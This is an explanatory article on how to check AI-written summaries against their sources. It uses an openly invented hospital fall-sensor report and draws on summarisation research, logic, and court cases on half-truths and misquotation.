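# Checking AI Summaries Against Their Sources: Acceptable Summarisation and Meaningful Distortion

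## What a fidelity review compares

A fidelity review compares a document, called the source, with a summary, which is a shorter or reworded version produced by an AI system. The review judges fidelity only against the source. The reviewer, who may be a person, a program or both, looks for differences between the two texts and decides which ones matter. Most do not. Cutting forty pages to one requires dropping material and choosing what to stress, so a reviewer who objected to every difference would reject every summary.

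Email programs, search pages and messaging apps now offer AI summaries, and few people who use them open the source. These readers have to trust that the summariser kept what was essential. *Loss by Omission*, a Digital Orientalist essay that tests three AI tools on a Buddhist text, treats this trust as the central issue. Good prose is a poor reason to trust a summary. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated summaries by people and by five large language models (text-generating systems like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) without knowing which was which. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on five-point scales for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than people for coherence.

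### What goes in and what comes out

Besides the two texts, the reviewer has to know what the summary is for and who will read it. In *Automatic summarising* (1998), the computer scientist Sparck Jones defined a summary as a reduction of a source that selects or generalises what is important in it, and insisted that nobody can evaluate one properly without knowing its purpose. She listed several uses for a summary, which can help someone find a document, preview it, decide whether to read it, recall it after reading, or do without it. A summary that replaces the source has to include much more than one that only prompts someone to open it.

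Sparck Jones was sceptical of comparing summaries directly with their sources. She accepted it as a quick check but thought it too weak for rigorous evaluation, partly because there is no simple way to list the key ideas of two texts and match them. She preferred to judge summaries by the decisions readers make with them. In her example, a service sends public librarians short summaries of book reviews, and the summaries are good if the librarians decide to buy the same books as they would have after reading the reviews. Running that test properly would take a large study. But it gives a reason for calling one missing sentence trivial and another serious, which a bare comparison does not, so a reviewer needs to know a summary's purpose and readers. More than twenty years later, *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) found that purpose still received little attention in work on automatic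 summaries.

The review produces a list of differences, labelled by kind, and a verdict on whether the summary is good enough for its reader and purpose. The verdict also depends on severity, the harm that a difference could do to someone who relies on the summary. A score alone would be much less useful, because nobody could tell from it which sentences to correct. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model grades a summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and a second step rewrites any summary with a grade below 4. The grader also explains each grade in a sentence or two, and the rewriting step receives those explanations.

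### The sensor report

The discussion from here to the verdict uses one example. The study and its hospital figures are invented. The source, called the sensor report, has eight sentences.

1. Fall sensors were fitted on two hospital wards from January to June 2026.
2. Falls numbered 22, against 31 in the previous six months.
3. There was no comparison ward.
4. Staffing rose in March.
5. Patients with dementia showed no reduction.
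6. Nurses reported nine false alarms a shift.
7. Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year.
8. The authors say the sensors may reduce falls and recommend a controlled trial before wider purchase.

There are three summaries, also invented. Their first reader is a hospital manager who has to decide whether to buy sensors for more wards and will not read the report itself.

- Summary A: "On two wards, falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted. There was no comparison ward, and the authors want a controlled trial before wider purchase."
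- Summary B: "Sensors cut falls by 29% in hospital patients, at £48,000 a ward a year."
- Summary C: "Falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted on two wards. Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year."

A fidelity review compares a summary with its source claim by claim. A claim is the smallest statement that a reviewer can check on its own. Sentence 8 contains two claims, because the authors say that the sensors may reduce falls and also recommend a controlled trial before wider purchase. Researchers define claims differently. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) counts only statements that evidence could show to be true or false. *VeriFact* (2025), a study on checking AI-written clinical text against patient records, counts any single assertion that cannot be split further, including hypotheses. A fidelity review needs the broader definition because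 an AI system can distort a hypothesis, such as "may reduce falls", as easily as a number.

A claim also has to make sense by itself. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "He was 25 years old", which fails because nothing identifies him. "George Harrison was 25 years old" still fails because it gives no date. The claim can be checked only once the sentence adds that this was his age when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released. Similarly, "Falls numbered 22" needs the wards and the six months from sentence 1.

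A claim is supported if a careful reader would accept that it follows from the source. To test this, Rashkin and colleagues propose putting "According to the source" before the claim and checking whether a reader would agree with the resulting sentence.

### Faithful and factual

A claim is faithful if it matches the source, whether or not the source is right, and factual if it is true of the world, whether or not it appears in the source. A claim can be both, neither, or only one of the two. Three of these four combinations appear in one example from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), in which several systems summarised a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning his party's primary for the London mayoral election.

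One system wrote that Goldsmith would contest the election, which is faithful and factual. Another wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor, which is neither, since there was no such politician. A third dated the election to 2016, which is factual but not faithful, because the year is correct but does not appear in the article. The journalist who wrote the BBC's own one-sentence summary had also added the year. A summary can be faithful but not factual only if the source itself is wrong. For example, a sample sentence in *VeriFact* gives the date of Einstein's Nobel Prize as 1968, thirteen years after his death, and a summary that repeated this date would be faithful but false.

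A fidelity review tests only for faithfulness to the source. Rashkin and colleagues did the same in their evaluations, treating the source as the reference and leaving its trustworthiness to other checks. Maynez and colleagues, however, favoured accepting true additions from background knowledge when they improve the summary, while noting that the field had no consensus. Their figures give some reason for caution. Of the summaries by their best system, 26.9% were faithful and a further 7.8% contained unsupported material that was true, but over 90% of that system's unsupported material was false. These systems date from 2020, so the percentages are no guide to current models.

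The choice of standard still changes results. On one of their five datasets, which involved explaining scientific papers to the public, Liu and colleagues found that human-written summaries scored below the average of the five models when the source was the only evidence. The human-written summaries' scores recovered once checkers could consult outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues suggest that human writers deliberately add background, most of it accurate, and that a check against the source alone counts all of it as error.

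Even a true addition is worth listing as a difference, because readers assume that everything in a summary comes from the source. If the summary adds that similar sensors failed elsewhere, the hospital manager will think this came from the sensor report. Even if the claim is true, she now has a wrong idea of what the report found. The reviewer can still pass the addition as harmless. Because the review checks the summary only against its source, a faithful summary of a mistaken source also passes, and somebody else has to catch the mistake.

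### Extracting and rewriting

Some summarising programs produce extracts, which consist of sentences copied from the source. Others write new sentences to convey the main points, as large language models ordinarily do. A reviewer can confirm with a plain text search that every sentence in an extract appears unchanged in the source, but copied sentences can still distort its meaning. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, had people examine 1,600 extracts from news articles, made by 16 systems. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the extracts, such as a pronoun separated from the person it referred to or a "but" that now followed the wrong sentence.

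The text search is useless once a summary rewords its source. Sentence 2 of the sensor report reads "Falls numbered 22, against 31 in the previous six months", and summary A has "falls dropped from 31 to 22". These share only three words, counting the numbers, and no two neighbouring words, yet they give the same result. Swapping the figures in the source produces "Falls numbered 31, against 22 in the previous six months", which uses the same ten words but turns an improvement into a deterioration. A program that compares strings (sequences of characters or words) would mark the faithful rewording as a large difference and the reversal as a small one.

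*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words but don't always mean the same thing. Its standard example pairs "flights from New York to Florida" with "flights from Florida to New York". Leading systems of the time, trained on earlier collections, judged fewer than 40% of the pairs correctly.

For decades, researchers scored summaries by counting the words and short phrases that two texts share, as the best-known measures, ROUGE and BLEU, do. In data from Maynez and colleagues, no version of ROUGE reached a correlation above 0.197 with human judgements of faithfulness, where 0 means no relation and 1 an identical ranking. A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another reached 0.431. Nguyen and colleagues have since compared 14 measures with human ratings across seven collections. One version of ROUGE reached a respectable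 0.55 on news articles. On long scientific papers, BLEU's correlation with accuracy was −0.61, so summaries with higher scores tended to be less accurate. Even a correlation of 0.55 would not help a reviewer much, because it describes a tendency over many summaries, and the reviewer needs to know which claim in a single summary is wrong.

Newer measures compare meaning and check the summary directly against the source. They are an improvement, but wording still affects their scores. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) edited summaries in seven ways that introduced no errors, such as replacing words with synonyms and splitting long sentences, then rescored them with six of these measures. The scores changed on all six, though only slightly on one.

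### Four kinds of difference

Once the reviewer compares claims and not words, the differences fall into four kinds.

- An addition is a claim in the summary that the source does not contain, like the year 2016 in the mayoral example.
- An altered claim is a claim of the source that the summary restates with different content, strength or attribution, as when one system turned Sadiq Khan, whom the BBC article named as Goldsmith's likely rival, into a former mayor of London.
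- An omission is a claim of the source that is missing from the summary, or a missing qualifier (words such as "may" or "in mice" that limit a claim), and The Digital Orientalist gives a case in which all three AI tools left out the only woman who acts on her own in the chapter they were summarising.
- A structural change is a change in the order, grouping or prominence of claims or in the links between them, as in an extract that joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash" when the source had them dying on the way up Mount Everest.

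Automatic scores are especially poor at detecting changes in structure. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) found that standard measures gave nearly the same scores to summaries with substantially different argument structures.

None of these four differences is a fault in itself. A difference becomes a distortion when it would lead someone using the summary for its purpose to a belief or decision that the source does not support. A summary can do this without containing any false or invented statements. Summary C contains only supported claims, since its first sentence follows from sentences 1 and 2 of the sensor report and its second repeats sentence 7 word for word. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in their news extracts, 4.9% of which were misleading even though they had no faulty pronouns or connectives. One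 extract could mislead readers into believing that a group of football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest. The manager who reads only summary C may be misled in the same way.

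## Why leaving things out is not in itself an error

Summary A leaves out four of the sensor report's eight sentences and summary C leaves out five. A still gives a fair account of the report, while C could lead the manager to buy sensors that nobody has shown to work. One extra missing sentence cannot explain that difference. Which material a summary drops matters more than how much. Logic settles part of the question of which cuts are acceptable, because some cuts leave text that no longer follows from the source.

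### Dropped claims and dropped qualifiers

A summary that drops whole claims and leaves the others intact still follows from its source, because "P and Q" implies P. For example, "falls dropped and staffing rose" implies "falls dropped". This holds however much the summary drops, so one sentence copied from a 300-page report can pass a check for whether it follows from the report.

Dropping a qualifier is riskier. If a summary shortens "the drug works in mice" to "the drug works", readers take it to be about patients, so deleting two words adds a claim that the source does not make.

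A summary can drop some qualifiers without harm, though. If some nurses on the night shift complained, then some nurses complained. Natural logic, a branch of logic that works on ordinary sentences without translating them into symbols, explains the difference through monotonicity, which is how making a phrase more general or more specific affects the truth of a sentence. In an upward position, making the phrase more general keeps a true sentence true. In a downward position, making it more specific does, but making it more general may not. Deleting a qualifier usually makes a phrase more general, as when "patients with dementia" becomes "patients". The deletion is therefore safe in an upward position, because it weakens the sentence, but unsafe in a downward position, because it strengthens it.

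| Original sentence | After the cut | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Some nurses on the night shift complained. | Some nurses complained. | Yes |
| No patient with dementia fell. | No patient fell. | No |
| Every ward with sensors hired more nurses. | Every ward hired more nurses. | No |
| Every ward bought sensors made in Denmark. | Every ward bought sensors. | Yes |
| The sensors or the extra nurses prevented falls. | The sensors prevented falls. | No |
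| Neither the sensors nor the extra nurses prevented falls. | The sensors did not prevent falls. | Yes |

The word "every" creates both a downward and an upward position. The noun after it is downward, because a claim about every ward covers more than a claim about every ward with sensors. The rest of the sentence is upward. Negation reverses the direction, and it also reverses the effect of "or". A positive sentence with "or" leaves open which half is true, so dropping one half makes a stronger claim. "Neither" denies both halves, so a summary can report one denial without the other.

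A small cut can badly distort a sentence's meaning. Sentence 5 of the sensor report is "Patients with dementia showed no reduction". Without "with dementia", it becomes "Patients showed no reduction", which contradicts the drop from 31 falls to 22 in sentence 2.

Leaving out conditions requires the same care. Suppose a report says that a hospital will buy sensors only if a trial succeeds and the price comes down. Both conditions are necessary, so a summary may drop one and say that the hospital will buy sensors only if a trial succeeds. If the report had said "if" instead of "only if", dropping the price condition would distort it, because the summary would mean that the hospital will buy sensors after a successful trial at any price. Dropping the word "only" causes a similar distortion, because it presents a necessary condition as a sufficient one.

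Removing a hedge such as "may" from an ordinary positive sentence makes the claim stronger. The sensor report says that the sensors may reduce falls. Summary B says "Sensors cut falls by 29%", which omits both the "may" and the fact that this is the report's opinion. The effect of a cut also depends on which part of the sentence is removed. The report recommends "a controlled trial before wider purchase", and a summary can safely shorten this to "a controlled trial". Cutting "a controlled trial before" instead would turn it into a recommendation for wider purchase.

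A reviewer can apply natural logic without knowing its vocabulary by asking whether each shortened sentence could be false while the original was true. If it could, the summary contains a new claim, and the reviewer has to look for support elsewhere in the source.

### One source, many good summaries

Any whole claim can be left out without breaking the logic, so something else has to determine which claims should stay. People who summarise the same text make different choices, and for years this made summaries hard to score. In 2003 the Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation programme for summarising systems, compared each summary with a single model summary written by a person, so a competent writer could score badly by choosing different facts from those in the model summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, human-written summaries could score as low as 0.1 and machine-written ones as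 high as 0.5.

In 2004 Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed using the disagreement as data. Their pyramid method starts with several human summaries of the same material. Annotators identify content units, which are pieces of information no longer than a clause that appear in at least one summary, however they are worded. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one of their examples, four people summarised news about the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland. All four wrote that two Libyans had been officially accused, so that unit had a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that unit had a weight of 3.

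Units of equal weight form a tier, and the tiers usually form a pyramid because writers agree on only a few facts. An ideal summary includes every unit from the top tier before any from the next. If the top tier has two units and the next has four, an ideal summary of four units contains both of the top ones and any two of the others, so six different summaries are equally good.

A summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that the same number of units could reach. Suppose four people summarise the sensor report for a general reader, using four units each, and their choices produce these weights.

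| Content unit | Weight |
|---|---|
| On two wards, falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted | 4 |
| There was no comparison ward | 3 |
| The authors want a controlled trial before wider purchase | 3 |
| Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year | 2 |
| Patients with dementia showed no reduction | 2 |
| Staffing rose in March | 1 |
| Nurses reported nine false alarms a shift | 1 |

Summary A contains the first three units, with a total weight of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. No other three units have a higher total, so its score is 10/10, or 1. Summary C contains the drop in falls and the cost, with a total weight of 4 + 2 = 6. The highest possible total for two units is 4 + 3 = 7, so C scores 6/7, or about 0.86. The highest possible total for four units is 12, and adding either the cost or the dementia finding to summary A would reach it.

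A score of 0.86 is high for a summary that could mislead a manager into a purchase. The pyramid measures how closely a summary's content matches what people tend to pick, and it scores each unit independently. Nenkova and Passonneau acknowledged that their account of ideal content ignores the order of units and the connections between them. They noticed that when two units are related, the lower-weighted one usually depends on the other, as the date of the indictment depends on there having been an indictment. In the sensor report, the highest-weighted unit, the drop in falls, also depends on a lower-weighted one, because readers can easily misinterpret the drop unless they know there was no comparison ward.

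The method also needs more human summaries than most reviewers could obtain. One person's summary of news about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three other human summaries but only 0.52 against nine, because it left out four facts that had high weight in the larger set. From tests on three sets of roughly 100-word summaries, Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that a pyramid needs at least five summaries. New content kept appearing even beyond that number, with about 34 to 40 distinct units in four summaries of the same material and about 60 in ten.

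This variation is good evidence against treating any one selection as correct. *The Pyramid Method*, a later article by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, states directly that summaries with different content can be equally good and informative. But the weights describe what a particular group of writers chose for the readers they had in mind. Sparck Jones's insistence on knowing a summary's purpose and audience therefore applies to these writers as well as to machines. Four nurses writing for colleagues on a dementia ward would probably all have included the dementia finding, which would have moved it to the top tier. Likewise, a reviewer who knows whether the reader is an accountant or a dementia nurse can break the tie between the cost and the dementia finding.

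### What readers infer from silence

Dropping whole claims is logically safe, but readers draw conclusions beyond what a text logically implies. The philosopher Paul Grice explained why in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them, and so is giving as much information as the situation calls for. When a speaker gives less, they look for a reason, and they often arrive at a belief that the words do not logically imply. Grice called such a belief an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. Anyone reading it concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, although the letter contains no such statement.

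Someone who reads a summary in place of the source reasons in much the same way. She assumes that the summariser processed the whole report and picked out what she needs to know, including any serious weakness in the evidence. If the summary mentions no such weakness, she concludes that the report contains none. She knows that much is missing, but she expects the missing parts to be minor. She can draw this inference even if the AI system did not intend it, because it depends only on her treating the output as she would treat a competent colleague's notes. Experiments can test whether readers of a given summary do so.

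A cut that passes the logical test can also create an implicature. Suppose the hospital will buy sensors only if a trial succeeds and the price comes down. A summary that mentions only the trial is accurate, but a supplier who reads it may believe that the trial is the last obstacle and so not lower the price.

Unlike a logical consequence, an implicature disappears if the speaker adds words that rule it out. The heading "Results and price only; the report also discusses weaknesses in the evidence" would stop a reader of summary C from assuming that the evidence was sound. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes would not do this, because it is about errors and C contains none.

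Without such a heading, the hospital manager could use summary C to work out a price for each fall prevented. Over six months the sensors on two wards cost £48,000 and there were nine fewer falls, which comes to about £5,300 a fall. She might reasonably think this a good price. But the calculation assumes that the sensors caused the whole drop, and the report doesn't support that assumption. There was no comparison ward to show what would have happened without sensors, and the extra staff who arrived in March could account for some of the difference. The report recommends a trial first. Summary C is therefore a distortion for this reader, even though each of its sentences is true to the source. An accountant who only needs the price of the sensors for a budget could safely use the same text.

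Summary A omits the dementia finding, and whether this matters also depends on the reader. A general reader who wants to know whether fall sensors work learns from A that the results look promising, that the study had no comparison ward and that its authors want a proper trial. The dementia finding would add detail without changing any of this.

The manager of a dementia ward would read summary A differently. Nothing in it suggests that the result differed between groups of patients, so she would assume that falls dropped among patients like hers, when the source found no reduction for them. The recommendation of a trial doesn't prevent this mistake, since she might volunteer her ward because she expects her patients to benefit. For her the omission is a distortion, which the summary could correct by adding "but patients with dementia showed no reduction". It should not go further and claim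 that sensors can never help these patients, because one small study doesn't prove that.

### Half-truths in law

Courts also have to distinguish harmless silence from misleading speech when deciding who is liable. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), a Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit of 0.5% for shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, its share price fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued under a securities rule that forbids companies from making false statements or leaving out important facts needed to keep their statements from being misleading.

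The Court held unanimously that this rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no particular meaning. A half-truth is accurate as far as it goes but leaves out critical qualifying information. A child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents commits a pure omission, but if he tells them that he had dessert, he tells a half-truth. The Court also cited the half-truth of a property seller who mentions two possible new roads near the land but not a third that might run through it.

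Under this rule, a court must identify a statement before it asks which missing fact makes that statement misleading. A reviewer can work in the same order. In summary C, the statement "Falls dropped from 31 to 22 after sensors were fitted" misleads the hospital manager because the summary omits that there was no comparison ward. Summary A leaves out the nine false alarms per shift, but this omission doesn't make any of its statements misleading.

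One of Moab's arguments was close to Grice's. Moab argued that investors know another regulation requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their revenue, so they take silence to mean that there are no such trends. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because it would turn every failure to disclose a required fact into a misleading half-truth, and would push a rule against fraud towards being a general disclosure rule. A fidelity review has more reason to take silence into account, since readers rely on a summary to contain the main points. But the Court's worry still applies, because if reviewers treated every silence as a claim that nothing else was important, every omission would be a distortion. They therefore have to ask what the particular reader needs for their purpose.

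American law punishes pure omissions in some documents. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for leaving required facts out of registration statements, which companies file when they offer securities. A hospital could similarly require every summary of a study to include the study's main weakness. A reviewer could then reject a summary that lacked it without asking what readers would infer. *Macquarie* is less helpful where no such rule exists, because the Court expressly declined to say when a statement is misleading as a half-truth.

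The U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) comes closer to a test. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued for libel over an article by the journalist Janet Malcolm. She had taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him, and some passages she put in quotation marks did not match the tapes. His lawyers argued that any deliberate change beyond correcting grammar made a quotation false. The Court disagreed because journalists have to edit speech. It asked instead whether the change had materially altered the meaning, and added that even an exact quotation can distort a speaker's meaning when taken out of context.

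Two of the six disputed passages involved cuts. In one, Masson had explained at length why he had taken back an old family name, saying that he "just liked it" and that it was a return to his roots. Malcolm shortened this and had him say "it sounded better". The Court found no material change because she had kept the gist. The other passage was about a request from Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, that Masson stay silent about his dismissal. On the tape, Eissler argues that silence would be honourable, would save face and might even get Masson his job back, and Masson says that Eissler "had the wrong man". Malcolm left out the last two reasons, so Masson seemed to be saying he was the wrong man to do the honourable thing. The Court ruled that this difference was material and that a jury might find it defamatory. Malcolm cut far more words from the name passage, but only the cut to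 Eissler's speech changed what Masson appeared to mean.

Libel also depends on the writer's state of mind, but a fidelity review does not. According to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a jury later found that some of the statements were false and one was defamatory, but that Malcolm had not shown the recklessness required for libel. The U.S. Supreme Court also discussed *Time, Inc. v. Pape*, its earlier decision on a magazine's summary of a government report on police abuses. The magazine described an incident of police brutality without mentioning that the details were allegations from a civil complaint. It won, partly because the report was ambiguous about whether the allegations were true. A fidelity reviewer would still have to record the missing "alleged", even if the mistake was innocent.

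The EU's Prospectus Regulation generally requires a prospectus, the document that investors receive when a company offers shares or bonds, to include a summary. Article 7 limits the number of risk factors in the summary to 15 (EUR-Lex, 2026, version consolidated to 5 June 2026). For two types of prospectus, it also limits the whole summary to seven A4 pages, plus a page for each guarantor. Companies may have to leave out true and relevant information to comply, so an omission can hardly be a fault in itself under the Regulation.

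Under Article 11, therefore, nobody is liable on the basis of the summary alone unless it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent when read with the rest of the prospectus, or lacks key information that would help investors decide whether to invest. The second condition specifies a reader and a decision, much as a fidelity review does. But Article 11 applies to the summary as read with the full prospectus, and people often read AI summaries on their own. A reviewer who assumed that the hospital manager would look up the missing facts in the sensor report would find nothing wrong with summary C.

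On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich granted a preliminary injunction over AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries at the top of Google's search pages, which had falsely associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies and that none of the linked sources made the connection. Google argued that users could check the results themselves, but the court did not accept this as a defence.

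According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that AI Overviews use their own words and contain claims that appear in no source, and that the people they harmed would have no remedy if the law treated them like ordinary search results. The court therefore distinguished them from a list of links, for which a search company is only an intermediary. Chambers' *Defamatory AI summaries* reports that the court saw the Overviews as new, independent statements that Google's system produced by evaluating and combining material from other websites. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood itself ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. In June Google said that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final, and that AI Overviews are designed to reflect information already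 on the web.

The false claims in the Munich case were additions, so the ruling does not establish whether an Overview containing only true sentences could be unlawful because of what it left out. The ruling does support judging a summary as a text in its own right, since accurate sources did not excuse the Overviews. By the same reasoning, an accurate sensor report does not excuse summary C.

### Fixing the purpose in advance

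One objection to a standard that depends on purpose is that a reviewer could use it to excuse anything. If summary C misleads a manager who is deciding on a purchase, whoever produced it can claim it was meant for the accountant. Justice White made a related complaint in *Masson*, writing that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." He thought a test of material change was harder to manage than asking whether the writer knew the quotation was wrong.

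The best protection is to write down the reader and the purpose before anyone looks at the summary. For the sensor report, the record might read: "Reader: a hospital manager who will not see the report. Purpose: deciding whether to buy sensors for more wards." Nobody can then defend summary C by appealing to the accountant's needs. The person who will rely on the summary, or who asked for it, should write the record, because whoever produced the summary benefits from an undemanding purpose. The Prospectus Regulation similarly names investors as the readers, and their investment decision as the purpose, for a whole class of documents.

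A dishonest or careless reviewer could choose a convenient purpose at the start. But once the purpose is written down, anyone can challenge it or compare it with how the summary is used. If the record names an accountant as the reader and the hospital sends the summary to its ward managers, the review has used the wrong reader. The purpose does not affect whether a claim follows from the source. "Sensors cut falls by 29%" goes beyond the sensor report whoever reads it. The purpose does affect how much harm the claim could do, and it determines which omissions matter.

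The reader is harder to name when a summary appears on a search page or a public website. One cautious approach is to consider the likely readers and choose the one with the most to lose from a mistake. If a hospital published summary A on its website, managers of dementia wards would be among the likely readers, so the summary would have to include the dementia finding. But each additional reader may need another claim, and a summary that served everyone would be almost as long as the source. At some point it makes more sense to state at the top who the summary is for.

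## Comparing the two texts claim by claim

Once the reader and purpose are on record, the reviewer can compare the two texts in both directions. Checking the summary's claims against the source finds additions and altered claims, and checking the source's claims against the summary finds omissions. Summary C would pass the first check, and only the second would show that it omits the comparison ward. Changes of order and emphasis have to be checked separately, because a list of claims does not record them.

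### Splitting the texts

The reviewer breaks both texts into claims and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Language models now do much of this work. *MaxIM* (2026), a study of summaries that grow in steps, gives a model the same instructions for splitting the source and the summary. The model must write each claim as a complete sentence with a single fact, replace words like "they" and "it" with nouns, and keep all factual information.

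Reviewers often need to add context to a claim as well as replace its pronouns. "Staffing rose in March" needs a year, and the reviewer can safely add 2026 because the study ran from January to June of that year. Adding "on the two wards" is riskier because sentence 4 does not specify where staffing rose. The wards are probably the intended location, but the reviewer would be adding an inference to the source.

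Programs also make mistakes at this stage. In *VetScore* (2026), which checks AI answers to veterinary questions, a manual check of 120 passages split by a program found problems in 11. In five the meaning had changed slightly, in three the splitting was incomplete, and in two a word such as "it" still had no clear reference. The program had not invented or lost any claims, and correcting its mistakes had little effect on the final scores.

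The size of the claims matters more, because splitting a sentence too finely separates qualifiers from the claims they limit. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) use the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." One program they tested splits this into several short facts, including the bare statement that France has a population of 64.5 million. If the source also gives a larger figure that includes the overseas departments, a checker could report a contradiction that does not exist. In the sensor report, splitting "Patients with dementia showed no reduction" into "Patients showed no reduction" and "The patients had dementia" distorts the finding just as deleting "with dementia" would.

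Splitting a summary too coarsely hides errors. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example in which a summary of an interview about air travel said that some airlines consider weather and labour problems to be beyond their control, but that experts disagree. This sentence contains four facts, and the interview supports only three. The expert thought that airlines could control their labour problems but accepted that they could not control the weather. A reviewer who treats the sentence as one claim will find an expert disagreeing with the airlines and may pass it. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a program made the same mistake, accepting claims with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them.

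A workable rule is to split a sentence wherever the source could support one part and not the other, and to keep words like "may", "if" and "in mice" attached to the claim they limit. The reviewer can then check that each claim follows from the original sentence and that together the claims contain everything in it.

*TriQua* offers a compromise. It stores "France has a population of 64.5 million" as a core claim and attaches the date and the exclusion as labelled qualifiers. The checker sees the whole claim but can mark the date alone as wrong. The core counts as one unit, as does each qualifier, so the French sentence with a wrong year would score two out of three. Liu and colleagues consider it unfair to reject the entire claim over one wrong year. Their method is good at locating errors, but partial credit is a poor measure of how harmful an error is. If a source reports that a drug works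 in mice and the summary replaces "in mice" with "in patients", only the qualifier is wrong, but that error could lead someone to take the drug.

### Matching and judging

For each claim, the reviewer looks for every relevant passage in the other text, including passages that count against the claim. Searching for shared words will miss some of them. For example, Summary B claims that the sensors caused the drop in falls. Two of the sentences that cast doubt on this are "There was no comparison ward" and "Staffing rose in March", and neither mentions sensors or falls.

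Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, measured how much it helps to match each claim with its own evidence. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims and asked a language model to judge the rumours against news articles. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.56 without the smaller claims. It scored 0.63 when it also received the smaller claims with correct labels, each beside the passages that people had chosen for it, and 0.59 when the researchers instead repeated all the evidence after every claim. When the labels came from a model that made mistakes, the score was 0.60 with matched passages and 0.43 with repeated evidence. Matched passages without any labels did not improve on the original score, and the model scored 0.55. The task was to judge rumours, not summaries, but a reviewer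 faces the same risk of losing the relevant sentence in a long source.

The reviewer then decides whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, either because it never mentions the claim or because it leaves the claim open. Some studies use finer labels. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a language model can also label a claim as vague, when the cited pages support it only in broader terms, or as ambiguous, when the pages disagree.

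The source has to support the whole claim. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a study of hospital summaries, uses a prompt that requires evidence for every meaningful part of a claim and draws attention to negation, quantities, dates and qualifiers. The prompt also includes the warning "This is not a semantic-similarity task", since a claim can closely resemble a passage and still differ from it on the point that matters.

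A check can be so strict that it rejects claims the source supports. A prompt in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) requires any number or date to match the source exactly. Summary B's "29%" would fail because the sensor report doesn't contain that figure. But a drop from 31 to 22 is 9 ÷ 31, or 29%, so a careful reader would accept the figure as supported by the report.

To check from source to summary, the reviewer asks whether the summary conveys each claim in the source. The claims need not match one to one. For example, "Falls dropped from 31 to 22" combines two counts that the source gives separately. The full comparison for summary B covers four claims from the summary and ten from the source.

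| Direction | Claim | Matching text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary to source | Falls dropped by 29% after the sensors arrived | Sentences 1 and 2 | Supported |
| Summary to source | The sensors caused the drop | Sentences 3, 4 and 8 | Neither |
| Summary to source | The result holds for hospital patients in general | Sentences 1 and 5 | Neither |
| Summary to source | Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year | Sentence 7 | Supported |
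| Source to summary | Two hospital wards had fall sensors from January to June 2026 | None that gives the wards or dates | Missing |
| Source to summary | The two wards had 22 falls in those six months | "by 29%", without the count | Missing |
| Source to summary | They had 31 falls in the six months before | "by 29%", without the count | Missing |
| Source to summary | The study had no comparison ward | None | Missing |
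| Source to summary | Staffing rose in March 2026 | None | Missing |
| Source to summary | Patients with dementia showed no reduction in falls | None | Missing |
| Source to summary | Nurses reported nine false alarms a shift | None | Missing |
| Source to summary | Sensors cost £48,000 a ward a year | "at £48,000 a ward a year" | Present |
| Source to summary | The authors say the sensors may reduce falls | "Sensors cut falls" | Altered |
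| Source to summary | The authors recommend a controlled trial before wider purchase | None | Missing |

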